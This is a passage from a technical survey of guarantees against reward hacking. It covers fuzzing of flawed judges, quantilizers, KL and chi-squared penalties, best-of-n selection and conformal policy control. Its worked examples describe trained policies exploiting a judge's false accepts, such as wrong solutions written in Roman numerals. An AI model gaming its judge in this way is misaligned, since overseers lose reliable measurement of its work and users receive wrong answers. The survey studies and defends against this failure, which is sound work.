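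Human checks only partly address this concern. Two people agreed closely with GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 of the static examples used by Huang and colleagues, but those answers did not come from a policy late in training. In the rubric experiments, panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria. On separate questions with verdicts from medical and science experts, they scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. Human experts agree with each other at about the same level. However, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as closely as the panel did, so the panel was not always right when it disagreed with that model's verdicts.

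### Searching for false accepts before training

Harm depends on which of the judge's errors a policy can reach, so a developer may learn more by searching for those errors than by testing the judge on another random sample. Three thousand random tests would usually miss the error in the judge that overrated solutions written in Roman numerals, but a tester who thought to try Roman numerals would find it with a single example.

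*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automated such a search with fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs to expose bugs. Ray tested hand-written checkers for mathematical answers, tool calls and code, each in a deliberately faulty version and a stricter one. The program altered answers in ways that exploit common mistakes in checkers and recorded where the two versions disagreed.

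The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray chose these cases to be difficult, so the percentages show how easily a search can find the flaws, not the false-accept rates on any policy's outputs. When the search had access only to the reward, two queries were enough to find a false accept in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and four were enough in every trial. A simple learning algorithm that chose among fixed answer templates received a reward of 0.97 from the faulty mathematics checker, although the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers.

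A search can also guide repairs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics checker's false accepts from 83% to 23% of the generated cases, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

The strict checkers accepted no wrong answers, but as Ray points out, this result covers only the generated cases. In each run, the strict mathematics checker evaluated 120 wrong answers. If these were independent draws from the generator, the rule of three would bound its false-accept rate on such draws at about 2.5%. A trained policy may still find a kind of error that nobody included in the search. Ray did not train a neural policy, and a language-model judge has far more possible inputs to search than a short program does.

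A search can also find no wrongly accepted answers because the judge failed to evaluate them. An existing validator for tool calls accepted none of Ray's 80 wrong examples because it could not read their format. Reports of such a result should therefore include how many cases the judge evaluated and whether it still accepts right answers.

Even after a judge has been repaired to fix every error that one search found, a new search can find more. Li, Wu and Liu, in work that Gupta and Joshi describe, searched for short additions that made judges accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judges to reject those answers. False accepts had caused eight collapses in their training runs, and none recurred with the repaired judges. But when they searched again, new additions made the repaired judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

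## Guarantees for policies kept close to a reference policy

Repairing a judge's known false accepts leaves others that the next search can find. A developer can instead limit the policy. She measures the judge's error on the outputs of a reference policy, usually the policy before optimization, and then forbids or penalizes policies that make some outputs much more likely than the reference policy does. Given such a limit, the earlier inequalities for a change of distribution bound the judge's error on the optimized policy's outputs. These inequalities hold for any two distributions, so they still apply when the policy has trained against the judge.

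### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple rule of this kind in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, a program built to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its objective about avoiding a crash. If the program always picks the highest-scoring plan, that plan may be one that crashes the market. Her alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random among high-scoring outputs:

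1. Rank the reference policy's possible outputs by score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under the reference policy.
3. Draw an output from the reference policy, restricted to the ones kept.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer. The tutoring service could approximate a quantilizer with q = 5% by drawing 1,000 solutions and showing the student a random one of the top 50.

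Let D(y) be the reference policy's probability of output y, Q(y) the quantilizer's, and c(y) any cost that is never negative. Step 3 multiplies the probability of each kept output by 1/q and sets the others to zero, so Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q for every output. Multiplying by the cost and summing gives

Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(y)·c(y).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds for any judge, including a broken one, and nobody has to write down the cost function.

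No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A bound that holds for every possible cost must hold when one output has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, so no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under that cap by making the highest-scoring outputs 1/q times as likely until their total probability reaches 1.

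In the earlier example, the judge gives its top score to wrong solutions in Roman numerals, which make up 0.01% of the reference policy's outputs. A quantilizer with q = 5% picks one of them 0.2% of the time, and one with q = 1% does so 1% of the time.

A quantilizer with q = 5% has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the reference policy. At that distance, the general KL bound allows an error rate of 0.1% to rise to about 53%, but the quantilizer's cap limits it to 2%.

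The bound is only useful if the reference cost is small. If 20% of the reference policy's solutions are wrong, the bound on the error rate for q = 5% is 400%. Similarly, an operator who uses q = 5% must be willing to accept up to twenty times the reference policy's risk of a market crash, so she needs to know that this risk is tiny.

The factor 1/q also applies to whole outputs. If a policy quantilized each of 20 reasoning steps separately with q = 50%, a complete solution could become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the reference policy.

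### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

KL-penalized training replaces the cap with a penalty. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's outputs exponentially by score. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence and scores lie between 0 and 1, an output can become up to e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference policy, or about 22,000 times for λ = 0.1.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows the harm with an example that has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other 0. Otherwise it gives a fourth answer, also worth 0. People compare n pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. For large n, neither rare answer appears in the data about 14% of the time. There is then no evidence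 about which rare answer is the good one, and the fitted reward may rank them in the wrong order.

If that happens with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.03, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer more than 99.9% of the time. A heavier penalty mostly fixes the problem in this small example, but Huang and colleagues also give a more complex one in which no penalty weight works well.

A different failure can occur when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the judge's score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

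The proof raises the combined probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds roughly c or more to the average score. If these outputs originally had combined probability p, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln((c/t)/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t² for t of at least 1. Raising the probability of a score above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ lifts the average score from 2 to about 200, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.0017 nats. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, raising the probability of such scores to 10⁻⁴ would require a divergence of about 100 nats. In both cases, 99.99% of the policy's outputs are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart",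 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

If the judge's error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference policy raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

They prove a similar result for choosing outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the chosen outputs falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q chooses outputs this way. Its expected cost is still at most 1/q times the reference cost, but its average quality may be no better than the reference average.

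Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences that it rated highly. A policy that output the best sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore seem safe from catastrophic Goodhart, although light-tailed scores are only evidence that the errors are light-tailed.

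A judge that scores from 0 to 1 can't have heavy tails. But bounding the scores doesn't prevent the failure with four answers, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.

### What a chi-squared penalty adds

If the penalty is λ/2 times the chi-squared divergence χ², the best policy multiplies D(y) by (score − c)/λ where this is positive and by zero elsewhere, with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The density ratio therefore grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it is at most 11. In the example with four answers, the best policy under this penalty with λ = 0.03 gives the worthless rare answer only 0.9% of the time.

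The χ² penalty suits this task because χ² also limits the judge's error. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs, and let C be a policy's coverage coefficient, which equals 1 + χ². The judge's average error on that policy's outputs is at most ε√C. The penalty grows in proportion to C, faster than this bound, so it eventually exceeds the judge's largest possible average overestimate. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows more slowly than the ratio's square root, so the judge's error can grow faster than a KL penalty.

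A short calculation gives a guarantee. Compare the optimized policy with any other policy, whose coverage coefficient is C*. The optimized policy's true reward falls short of the other's by at most

ε√C* + λC*/2 + ε²/(2λ).

The first two terms account for the judge underrating the other policy and for the penalty on that policy. The last term is the most by which the judge's overrating of the optimized policy can exceed that policy's penalty. Setting λ = ε/√C* makes the total 2ε√C*. With an error ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C* = 4, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The bound doesn't depend on the optimized policy's own coverage coefficient.

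Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. With n comparisons, the trained policy's shortfall against another policy shrinks in proportion to √(C*/n), provided that the policy class includes the ideal regularized policy. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best λ depends on C*, which the developer may not know.

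Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* starts from a different assumption, that the judge's scores and the true rewards are correlated on the reference policy's outputs. Let ρ be that correlation, and measure both quantities in standard deviations from their reference averages. The score then equals ρ times the true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimization can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ², so for a positive ρ

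true gain ≥ ( gain in score − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ) / ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and training raises the score by 2 standard deviations. The true reward has then risen by at least 0.77 standard deviations if χ² is 9, but if χ² is 25 the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. In tasks with many steps, χ² has to measure the difference in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend regularizing these frequencies because a KL penalty on actions alone can be ineffective.

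### Selecting pessimistically from finished candidates

The same approach works without any training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues consider methods that can only draw candidates from the reference policy and score them. For every such method, and any coverage limit C* from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a task on which the method falls at least ε√C*/4 short of some policy within that limit. The guarantee of 2ε√C* is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor.

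Best-of-n doesn't always reach this limit. Its shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, even with the n that best balances the two terms of its bound given earlier. For ε = 0.001, that is ten times as large, ignoring constants. A developer also can't easily find the best n, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

For tasks with only right and wrong answers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that is always right can make each right answer ten times as likely as the reference policy does. The maximum and average density ratios are then both 10, and best-of-n matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor when n is about 10·ln(1/ε), ignoring constants, or about 30 candidates for ε = 0.05.

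Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce:

1. Draw N candidates from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the constant c for which the average of max(0, score − c)/λ over the candidates is 1.
3. Draw new candidates one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, score − c), scaled so that a candidate with the highest possible score always passes.
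4. Return the first accepted candidate. If none of N candidates passes, return one further draw.

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's solutions are excellent and score 0.9, 0.1% are wrong but score 1, and the rest are mediocre and score 0.5. The table compares the policy this method approximates with the one a KL penalty would produce.

| λ | Excellent, chi-squared | Wrong, chi-squared | Excellent, KL | Wrong, KL |
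|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.6% | 84% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1.5% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 11% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

The chi-squared policy performs well over a wider range of λ, but it too fails when λ is small enough. Best-of-n returns a wrong solution 63% of the time at n = 1,000 and nearly always at n = 10,000.

The theorem for InferenceTimePessimism has the same three terms as the calculation above, up to constants. For scores between 0 and 1, it requires N to be at least of order 1/λ times a logarithmic factor. Drawing more candidates than that can't push performance below the guaranteed level. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way could take on the order of e^(1/λ) candidates.

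Huang and colleagues ran experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and 8,192 candidates per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better (13.1% against 12.4%). Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because they reported results for its best λ but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

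### Is squared error the right measure?

Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026 that this analysis measures the judge's error in the wrong way. Doubling all of a judge's scores doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it changes the squared error. Most reward models are also based on human comparisons, which don't assign a true numerical value to any answer.

One analysis measures the rate η at which the judge and the true reward disagree about which of two random reference answers is better, counting ties as half. It evaluates a policy by its win rate, the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the reference policy. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

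Too large an n still leads best-of-n to exploit the judge's errors, so they propose a regularized version that draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. This is the practical quantilizer described above, with q = 1/M. Up to a constant, its win rate falls short of another policy's by at most

Mη + (excess of the other policy's density ratio over M) + 1/N,

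where the excess is an average over the reference policy's outputs. Since N appears only in the last term, drawing more candidates can't weaken the bound. For any chosen factor, Sriraman and Block also construct a case where the chi-squared method's shortfall in win rate is larger than this method's by that factor, even with the best λ.

The two papers measure different kinds of loss, so they don't contradict each other. Sriraman and Block show that a small η doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. If 1% of a policy's answers become seriously harmful, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point. For the tutoring service, where solutions are either right or wrong, the two measures differ only by a constant factor.

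A developer who worries about rare but serious harm can still use Sriraman and Block's rule. It makes no output more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, so it also caps expected harm, however harm is measured, at M times the reference policy's level.

### A bound for RLHF with three sources of error

These results take the policy's distribution as known. In RLHF, a developer estimates the policy's performance from a sample of its own outputs, with rewards from a learned judge. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between this estimate and the true objective, which is the true reward minus λ times the KL divergence. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, n prompts, and K responses to each prompt. Many implementations also clip the logarithm of each density ratio to lie between −τ and τ, so that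 a few extreme texts don't dominate the estimate. The bound is the sum of three terms:

- **Sampling error** comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. It is at most (1 + 2λτ)·( √(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK) ), with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Reward shift error** comes from applying the judge to a policy other than the one it was trained on. It is at most ε·√(1 + χ²), where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on its training distribution.
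- **KL clipping error** is at most λ times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratios.

With 3,000 prompts, four responses to each, δ = 0.05, λ = 0.05 and τ = 10, the sampling term is 0.08. If ε is 0.05 and χ² is 24, the reward shift term is 0.25. If 2% of responses exceed the clipping limit by an average of 5 nats, the clipping term is 0.005. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the sampling term but leaves the reward shift term at 0.25, because a larger sample of the policy's outputs doesn't correct the judge that scores them.

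Tang and colleagues also split the reward shift factor into one part for new prompts and one for the changed policy. If the first is 2 and the second is 5, the judge's error can grow tenfold. Their basic theorem holds for a policy chosen before the evaluation. A second theorem covers a policy chosen from M saved checkpoints by its evaluation score, and it adds ln M inside the square roots of the sampling term. Comparing M judges had a similar effect on the bound for held-out error. Both theorems require χ² to be finite, so the judge's training distribution must include every output the new policy can produce.

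### The price of staying close

A cap on the density ratio limits improvement and error by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy solves 0.1% of hard problems, and the judge accepts wrong solutions on 0.1% of attempts. With a cap of 10, the new policy can solve at most 1% of the problems and have wrong solutions accepted on at most 1% of attempts. Solving most of the problems would take a cap of nearly 1,000, which would raise the error bound to almost 100%. Keeping errors below 1% with a cap of 1,000 would require an error rate below 0.001% under the reference policy, and certifying that rate takes about 300,000 tests without a mistake.

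The guarantee is therefore strongest for policies that change little, such as one that already solves a third of the problems and needs to triple its chance of being right. If a policy must learn to do something its reference policy almost never does, the judge could fail almost completely without violating the bounds.

Moving in small steps doesn't avoid this problem, because the increases multiply. If each of ten training rounds at most doubles the probability of any output, and the new policy then becomes the reference, an output can end up 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start. The developer can use a factor of 2 for each round only if she remeasures the judge's error on each new reference policy and finds it still low.

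She also needs a trustworthy figure for that error. For right-or-wrong verdicts, she can get one from a held-out test on the reference policy's outputs. For numerical rewards, Tang and colleagues note that comparison labels typically aren't enough to determine the squared error that their bound requires. She can instead choose the limit directly from calibration data.

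## Conformal guarantees when the system chooses its own inputs

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold from calibration data. Its rank argument requires the new output to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but an optimized policy's outputs are not. Statisticians first extended the method to outputs from a different but known distribution, and then to distributions that depend on earlier data. A recent version uses the calibration data to decide how much the policy may change.

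### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an example's weight as the probability that it is the new one, given the collection but not its order. Suppose someone shuffles 99 wrong solutions from the reference policy together with one wrong solution from a new policy. If the policies were identical, each solution would have a 1% chance of being the new one. In general, a solution's chance is proportional to its density ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This is because the probability of the collection with solution i as the new one is the product of all 100 reference probabilities times the density ratio of solution i, and that product is the same for every i.

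For example, suppose geometry accounts for 10% of the reference policy's wrong solutions and 50% of the new policy's, and that within geometry and within everything else, the two policies' wrong solutions have the same distribution. The density ratio is then 5 for geometry and 5/9 for everything else. If 9 of the 99 calibration solutions are in geometry, their weights add up to 45, and the weights of the other 90 add up to 50. The new solution has a weight of at most 5, so the total is at most 100.

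Suppose the developer wants to cap false accepts at 10%. Without weights, nine of the 99 calibration scores may lie above the threshold. With weights, the new solution uses 5 of the permitted 10 points, so the calibration scores above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 5. That is enough for nine solutions from other subjects but only one from geometry.

The developer needs the density ratios only up to a constant factor, because a common factor cancels when she divides by the total. So she doesn't have to know how often either policy is wrong. But large ratios make the guarantee useless. If the new policy could write a solution with a ratio of 1,000 while the ratios of the 99 old solutions still added up to 95, the new solution would have 91% of the total weight, so no cap below 91% would be possible.

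### When the data shape the policy

These weights are correct only if the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues dropped this condition in 2022 for biomolecular design, where researchers measure some molecules, train a model on the results and use it to propose the next ones. They called the problem feedback covariate shift, because the distribution of new inputs depends on data already collected. To weight an example, the analyst must work out which policy would have resulted if that example had been the new input, and so absent from the data.

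In 2024, Prinster and colleagues extended the approach to many rounds. The weight of an example becomes the total probability of all the orders in which the data could have arrived with that example last. Ten calibration examples give 3.6 million orders per weight, and a hundred give about 10¹⁵⁸, so in practice the weights have to be approximated.

Even with exact weights, these methods describe only the risk of a fixed policy. If a developer uses the results to choose a policy, her choice depends on the calibration data in a way the weights don't account for. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a true error rate of 12%, and she estimates each rate independently with a standard error of 2 percentage points. There is a 97% chance that at least one estimate falls below 10%, so if she is willing to deploy any policy with an estimate below 10%, she will almost always deploy one, and its true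 error rate will be 12%.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from control engineering. A controller must keep a number x from falling below zero. In its model, a positive control signal pushes x up, but in the real system it pushes x down. The calibration runs all use a negative signal, so x rises and every run is safe. The engineer measures the model's error in these runs and builds a new controller with a safety margin of that size. At x = 0, the new controller applies a positive signal at least as large as the margin, and x falls below zero. The calibration was valid for the old controller, but adding the margin replaced that controller with a new one.

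### Clipping the optimized policy

Conformal Policy Control treats the choice of policy as part of the calibration. It starts with a reference policy π₀ whose risk is acceptable and an optimized policy π_t, which the developer may have trained in any way, including against a learned judge. For a number β, the clipped policy gives each output y a probability proportional to

min( π_t(y), β·π₀(y) ).

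The clipped policy is the reference policy when β is small enough and the optimized policy when β is large enough. For values in between, clipping removes probability from the outputs with the highest density ratios.

Suppose the tutoring service's reference policy solves 30% of problems, says it can't solve nearly 70%, and gives wrong solutions in Roman numerals to 0.01%. The judge overrates those wrong solutions. After training against the judge, the policy solves 60% of problems, says it can't solve 10%, and gives wrong solutions in Roman numerals to 30%.

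| β | Right | Admits defeat | Wrong, in Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 70% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.025% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 85% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Clipping works well here because training doubled the probability of correct solutions but made wrong ones 3,000 times as likely. It would not help if good and bad outputs had similar density ratios.

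### Searching for β from cautious to bold

The method for choosing β builds on conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed to cap an average loss instead of the chance that a prediction set misses the truth. Their method has a setting λ, and each example's loss must never increase as λ increases. With n calibration losses between 0 and B, the analyst picks the smallest λ at which

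( sum of the n losses + B ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the unknown loss on the new example. The expected loss on that example is then at most α.

Clipping breaks the requirement that risk move in one direction as β increases. If admitting defeat also counted as a loss, the total loss in the table would fall from 70% at β = 0.1 to 14% at β = 2, then rise to 40% at β = 3,000. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the lowest, most cautious β, raise it step by step, and stop before the first value where the estimated risk exceeds α.

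In a first round, all the calibration outputs come from the reference policy. Let ρᵢ be the density ratio of output i under the optimized policy and ℓᵢ its true loss. The clipped policy's density ratios are proportional to min(ρᵢ, β), and no output can have a weight above β, so the estimated risk is at most

( β·B + Σ ℓᵢ·min(ρᵢ, β) ) / ( β + Σ min(ρᵢ, β) ).

Suppose teachers mark 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs, a wrong solution counts as a loss of 1, and α is 5%. With 90% probability, none of the 1,000 outputs is a wrong solution in Roman numerals. In that case, the sum in the numerator is zero, the sum in the denominator is about 700, and the search stops at β = 37, where the clipped policy solves 85% of problems and gives a wrong solution on 0.5%.

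The search stopped even though the teachers never saw the error that training had amplified, because the term β·B assigns the maximum loss to an output that the calibration data may not represent. This term grows as the policy moves further from the one that produced the calibration data. More data reduces the term's effect and lets the search go further. If the teachers marked 10,000 outputs and one was a wrong solution in Roman numerals, β would be about 184 and the true error rate would be 2.6%.

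### The theorem and its stability term

For losses between 0 and B, and a reference policy with a risk of at most α, Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy satisfies

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε.

ε measures how much the selected β depends on any single example. If β is computed twice from the calibration examples and the new output together, leaving out a different example each time, the average difference between the two results, as a fraction of the smaller one, must be at most ε. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the expected loss is at most 6.9%.

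The proof uses a hypothetical analyst who also knows the loss on the new output. Any fixed β up to the value she would choose has a risk of at most α. The real search uses the worst possible loss for the new output, so it never selects a β larger than hers. However, the selected β is not fixed, because it depends on which of the examples happened to be the new one. The stability term accounts for this dependence. Changing β by some factor changes each output's probability under the clipped policy by at most the same factor, so a small relative change in β can add only a little risk.

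A cautious search would not be enough without some such condition. Prinster and colleagues show this for their generalized version of conformal risk control, which sets a parameter of the loss and leaves the policy unchanged. They construct three loss functions with a maximum of 1.5α. Whichever one belongs to the new example, the search using the other two stops at the setting where the new example has its maximum loss. The expected loss is therefore 1.5α, although every search follows the procedure. If the losses change by at most K times the change in the setting, the generalized method guarantees an expected loss of at most α + Kε, where ε is now an absolute difference. K depends on the environment and may be unknown. Clipping avoids this problem because its smoothness follows from the formula for the policy.

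The theorem doesn't give a value for ε. In the example with 1,000 marked outputs, one wrong solution in Roman numerals would have lowered β from 37 to 18. β is most likely to be this sensitive when serious errors are rare, so a developer should check how much β changes when she swaps examples before treating α as the actual limit.

### Sampling from the clipped policy

To compute a clipped probability exactly, the developer would have to add up the clipped values for every possible text. Rejection sampling avoids this step:

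1. Draw an output y from the optimized policy.
2. Accept it with probability min( 1, β·π₀(y)/π_t(y) ).
3. If it is rejected, draw again.

With β = 37, this method always accepts the right solutions in the example and about 1.2% of the wrong ones in Roman numerals, using 1.4 draws on average. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the reference policy and accept an output with probability min(1, π_t(y)/(β·π₀(y))). Both versions use the two policies' likelihoods without running the judge, so extra draws don't create more chances for the judge to pass a wrong solution.

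Long texts can require many more draws. If each token in a 500-token solution becomes 2% more likely, the density ratio is about 20,000. With β = 37, that solution would pass only about once in 540 draws, even if it is no worse than before.

### What the experiments measured

The hardest test was a synthetic version of protein design. A transformer with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens. Some pairs of neighbouring tokens made a sequence infeasible, and the aim was to find feasible sequences that contained four hidden patterns. Prinster and colleagues first trained the model on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then updated it each round with direct preference optimization. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Control kept that share close to the chosen limit, and the proposals still improved over time. Limits above 60%, which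 are far looser than a tutoring service would accept, gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

In a second experiment, a learner chose which records to label from data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers marked some unusual records as infeasible and set the target violation rate, α, to 20%. The method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, and on some datasets the error was lower than without control. A third experiment, on a two-dimensional optimization problem, used a limit of 40%. A standard method exceeded the limit at all three sampling temperatures tested, while the controlled version stayed well below it with similar or better rewards.

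These results support the theory, but programs determined feasibility exactly in the sequence task, and the constraints in the other two tasks were also artificial. None of the three tasks involved a policy trained against a learned judge. The paper's natural-language experiment used generalized conformal risk control to filter finished answers, so it didn't test clipping on a language model that writes for people.

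### Where the assumptions may fail

The developer needs a reference policy whose risk is at most α. Prinster and colleagues point out that any baseline meets this requirement if she sets α high enough, but the guarantee is then weaker. She can check the assumption on the calibration data, and if no value of β passes, the method falls back on the reference policy. The optimized policy can only use behaviour for which the reference policy provides evidence, so the method still gives up any improvement that would require moving far from the reference policy.

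The developer also needs both policies' likelihoods, which a customer who can use a model only through a company's interface may not be able to compute. When policies reason at length before answering, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The developer would therefore have to treat the reasoning and the answer as one long output, which makes extreme ratios more likely. She could estimate density ratios from samples, but Prinster and colleagues note that errors in the estimates void the guarantee.

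The distribution of prompts must stay the same, because clipping corrects for the change in how the policy answers but not for a new curriculum with different problems. If the prompt distribution changes, the developer has to recalibrate or accept some gap between the target risk and the actual risk.

After the first round, the method also relies on approximate weights. Prinster and colleagues treat all past outputs as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, which reduces the sum over orders to a simple ratio. They estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposals. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence that risk stays near α in later rounds is experimental.

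Finally, the guarantee is only marginal, like that of split conformal prediction, so a particular calibrated policy may exceed α.

### The losses must be true labels

The proof treats each ℓᵢ as the actual loss. If a learned judge supplies the losses, the theorem bounds how often the judge flags an output, and training against the judge already lowers that rate.

Suppose the service labels 100,000 of the reference policy's outputs, ten of which are wrong solutions in Roman numerals. With teachers' labels and α = 5%, the search stops at β = 335, and 4.6% of the clipped policy's outputs are wrong. If the judge supplies the labels instead, it accepts all ten wrong solutions, so every recorded loss is zero and the search continues to β = 3,000. The service then deploys the fully optimized policy, which gives wrong solutions 30% of the time. A larger sample does harm here because it shrinks the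 conservative term β·B while the judge still records no errors.

The natural-language experiment shows how easily this substitution happens. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from a collection of 4,851 medical questions, GPT-4o divided the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. The procedure kept only the claims with high confidence scores and limited the share of kept claims that were false. That share stayed at or below all 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, and the procedure kept at least as many true claims as two competing methods. But a claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support for it, so the result carries over to medical accuracy only as far as those verdicts are correct.

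A judge can still supply the reward, because the theorem places no condition on how the optimized policy was trained. True labels are needed only for the calibration outputs, which come from the reference policy in the first round, so the teachers don't have to mark any of the optimized policy's work before it is first deployed.

### Bounding the effect of each policy update

Another approach limits how much an update can change the score used for calibration. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car's planner predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps the car out of a zone around that path. Conformal calibration sets the zone's radius from earlier runs, but the pedestrian may react differently when an update changes how the car drives.

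They use adversarially robust conformal prediction. If changing the outcome by at most r can raise its score by at most M, then raising the ordinary threshold from q to q + M keeps it valid for every such change. When the score changes by at most L times the change in the outcome, M = L·r. The score in the example is the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths, so L = 1. If the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the planned update can move the pedestrian's path by at most 0.1 metres, the new radius is 1.3 metres. The car then drives with the updated plan, collects new data and recalibrates.

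The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data if the threshold is made slightly stricter than usual. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, a planner that is allowed to fail 10% of the time must be calibrated for a failure rate of 6.1%. The engineer must also know a safe starting radius and a limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car. The 2026 work on controllers applies the same idea to a model's error, using a "distribution shift budget" to limit how much the error may grow in one update.

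Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate after each change without adding a margin for the next one. They prove that the process converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. The first is how far the threshold moves when the distribution moves, and the second is how far the distribution moves when the threshold does. In simulations, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But before the process converges, each threshold comes from data on the previous controller, so the guarantee for the current one is incomplete.

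A useful M seems hard to obtain for text. A small change in a car's controls moves every path a little, but a small change in a language model's probabilities leaves most outputs unchanged and replaces a few with entirely different ones. Closeness between texts doesn't help much either, because removing a minus sign can make a correct solution wrong. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the only bound that always holds is M = 1, which is uninformative. Measuring distance between numerical representations of texts would require proof that nearby texts have similar true losses, and adversarial examples show that even a judge's own scores can change sharply between nearby inputs.

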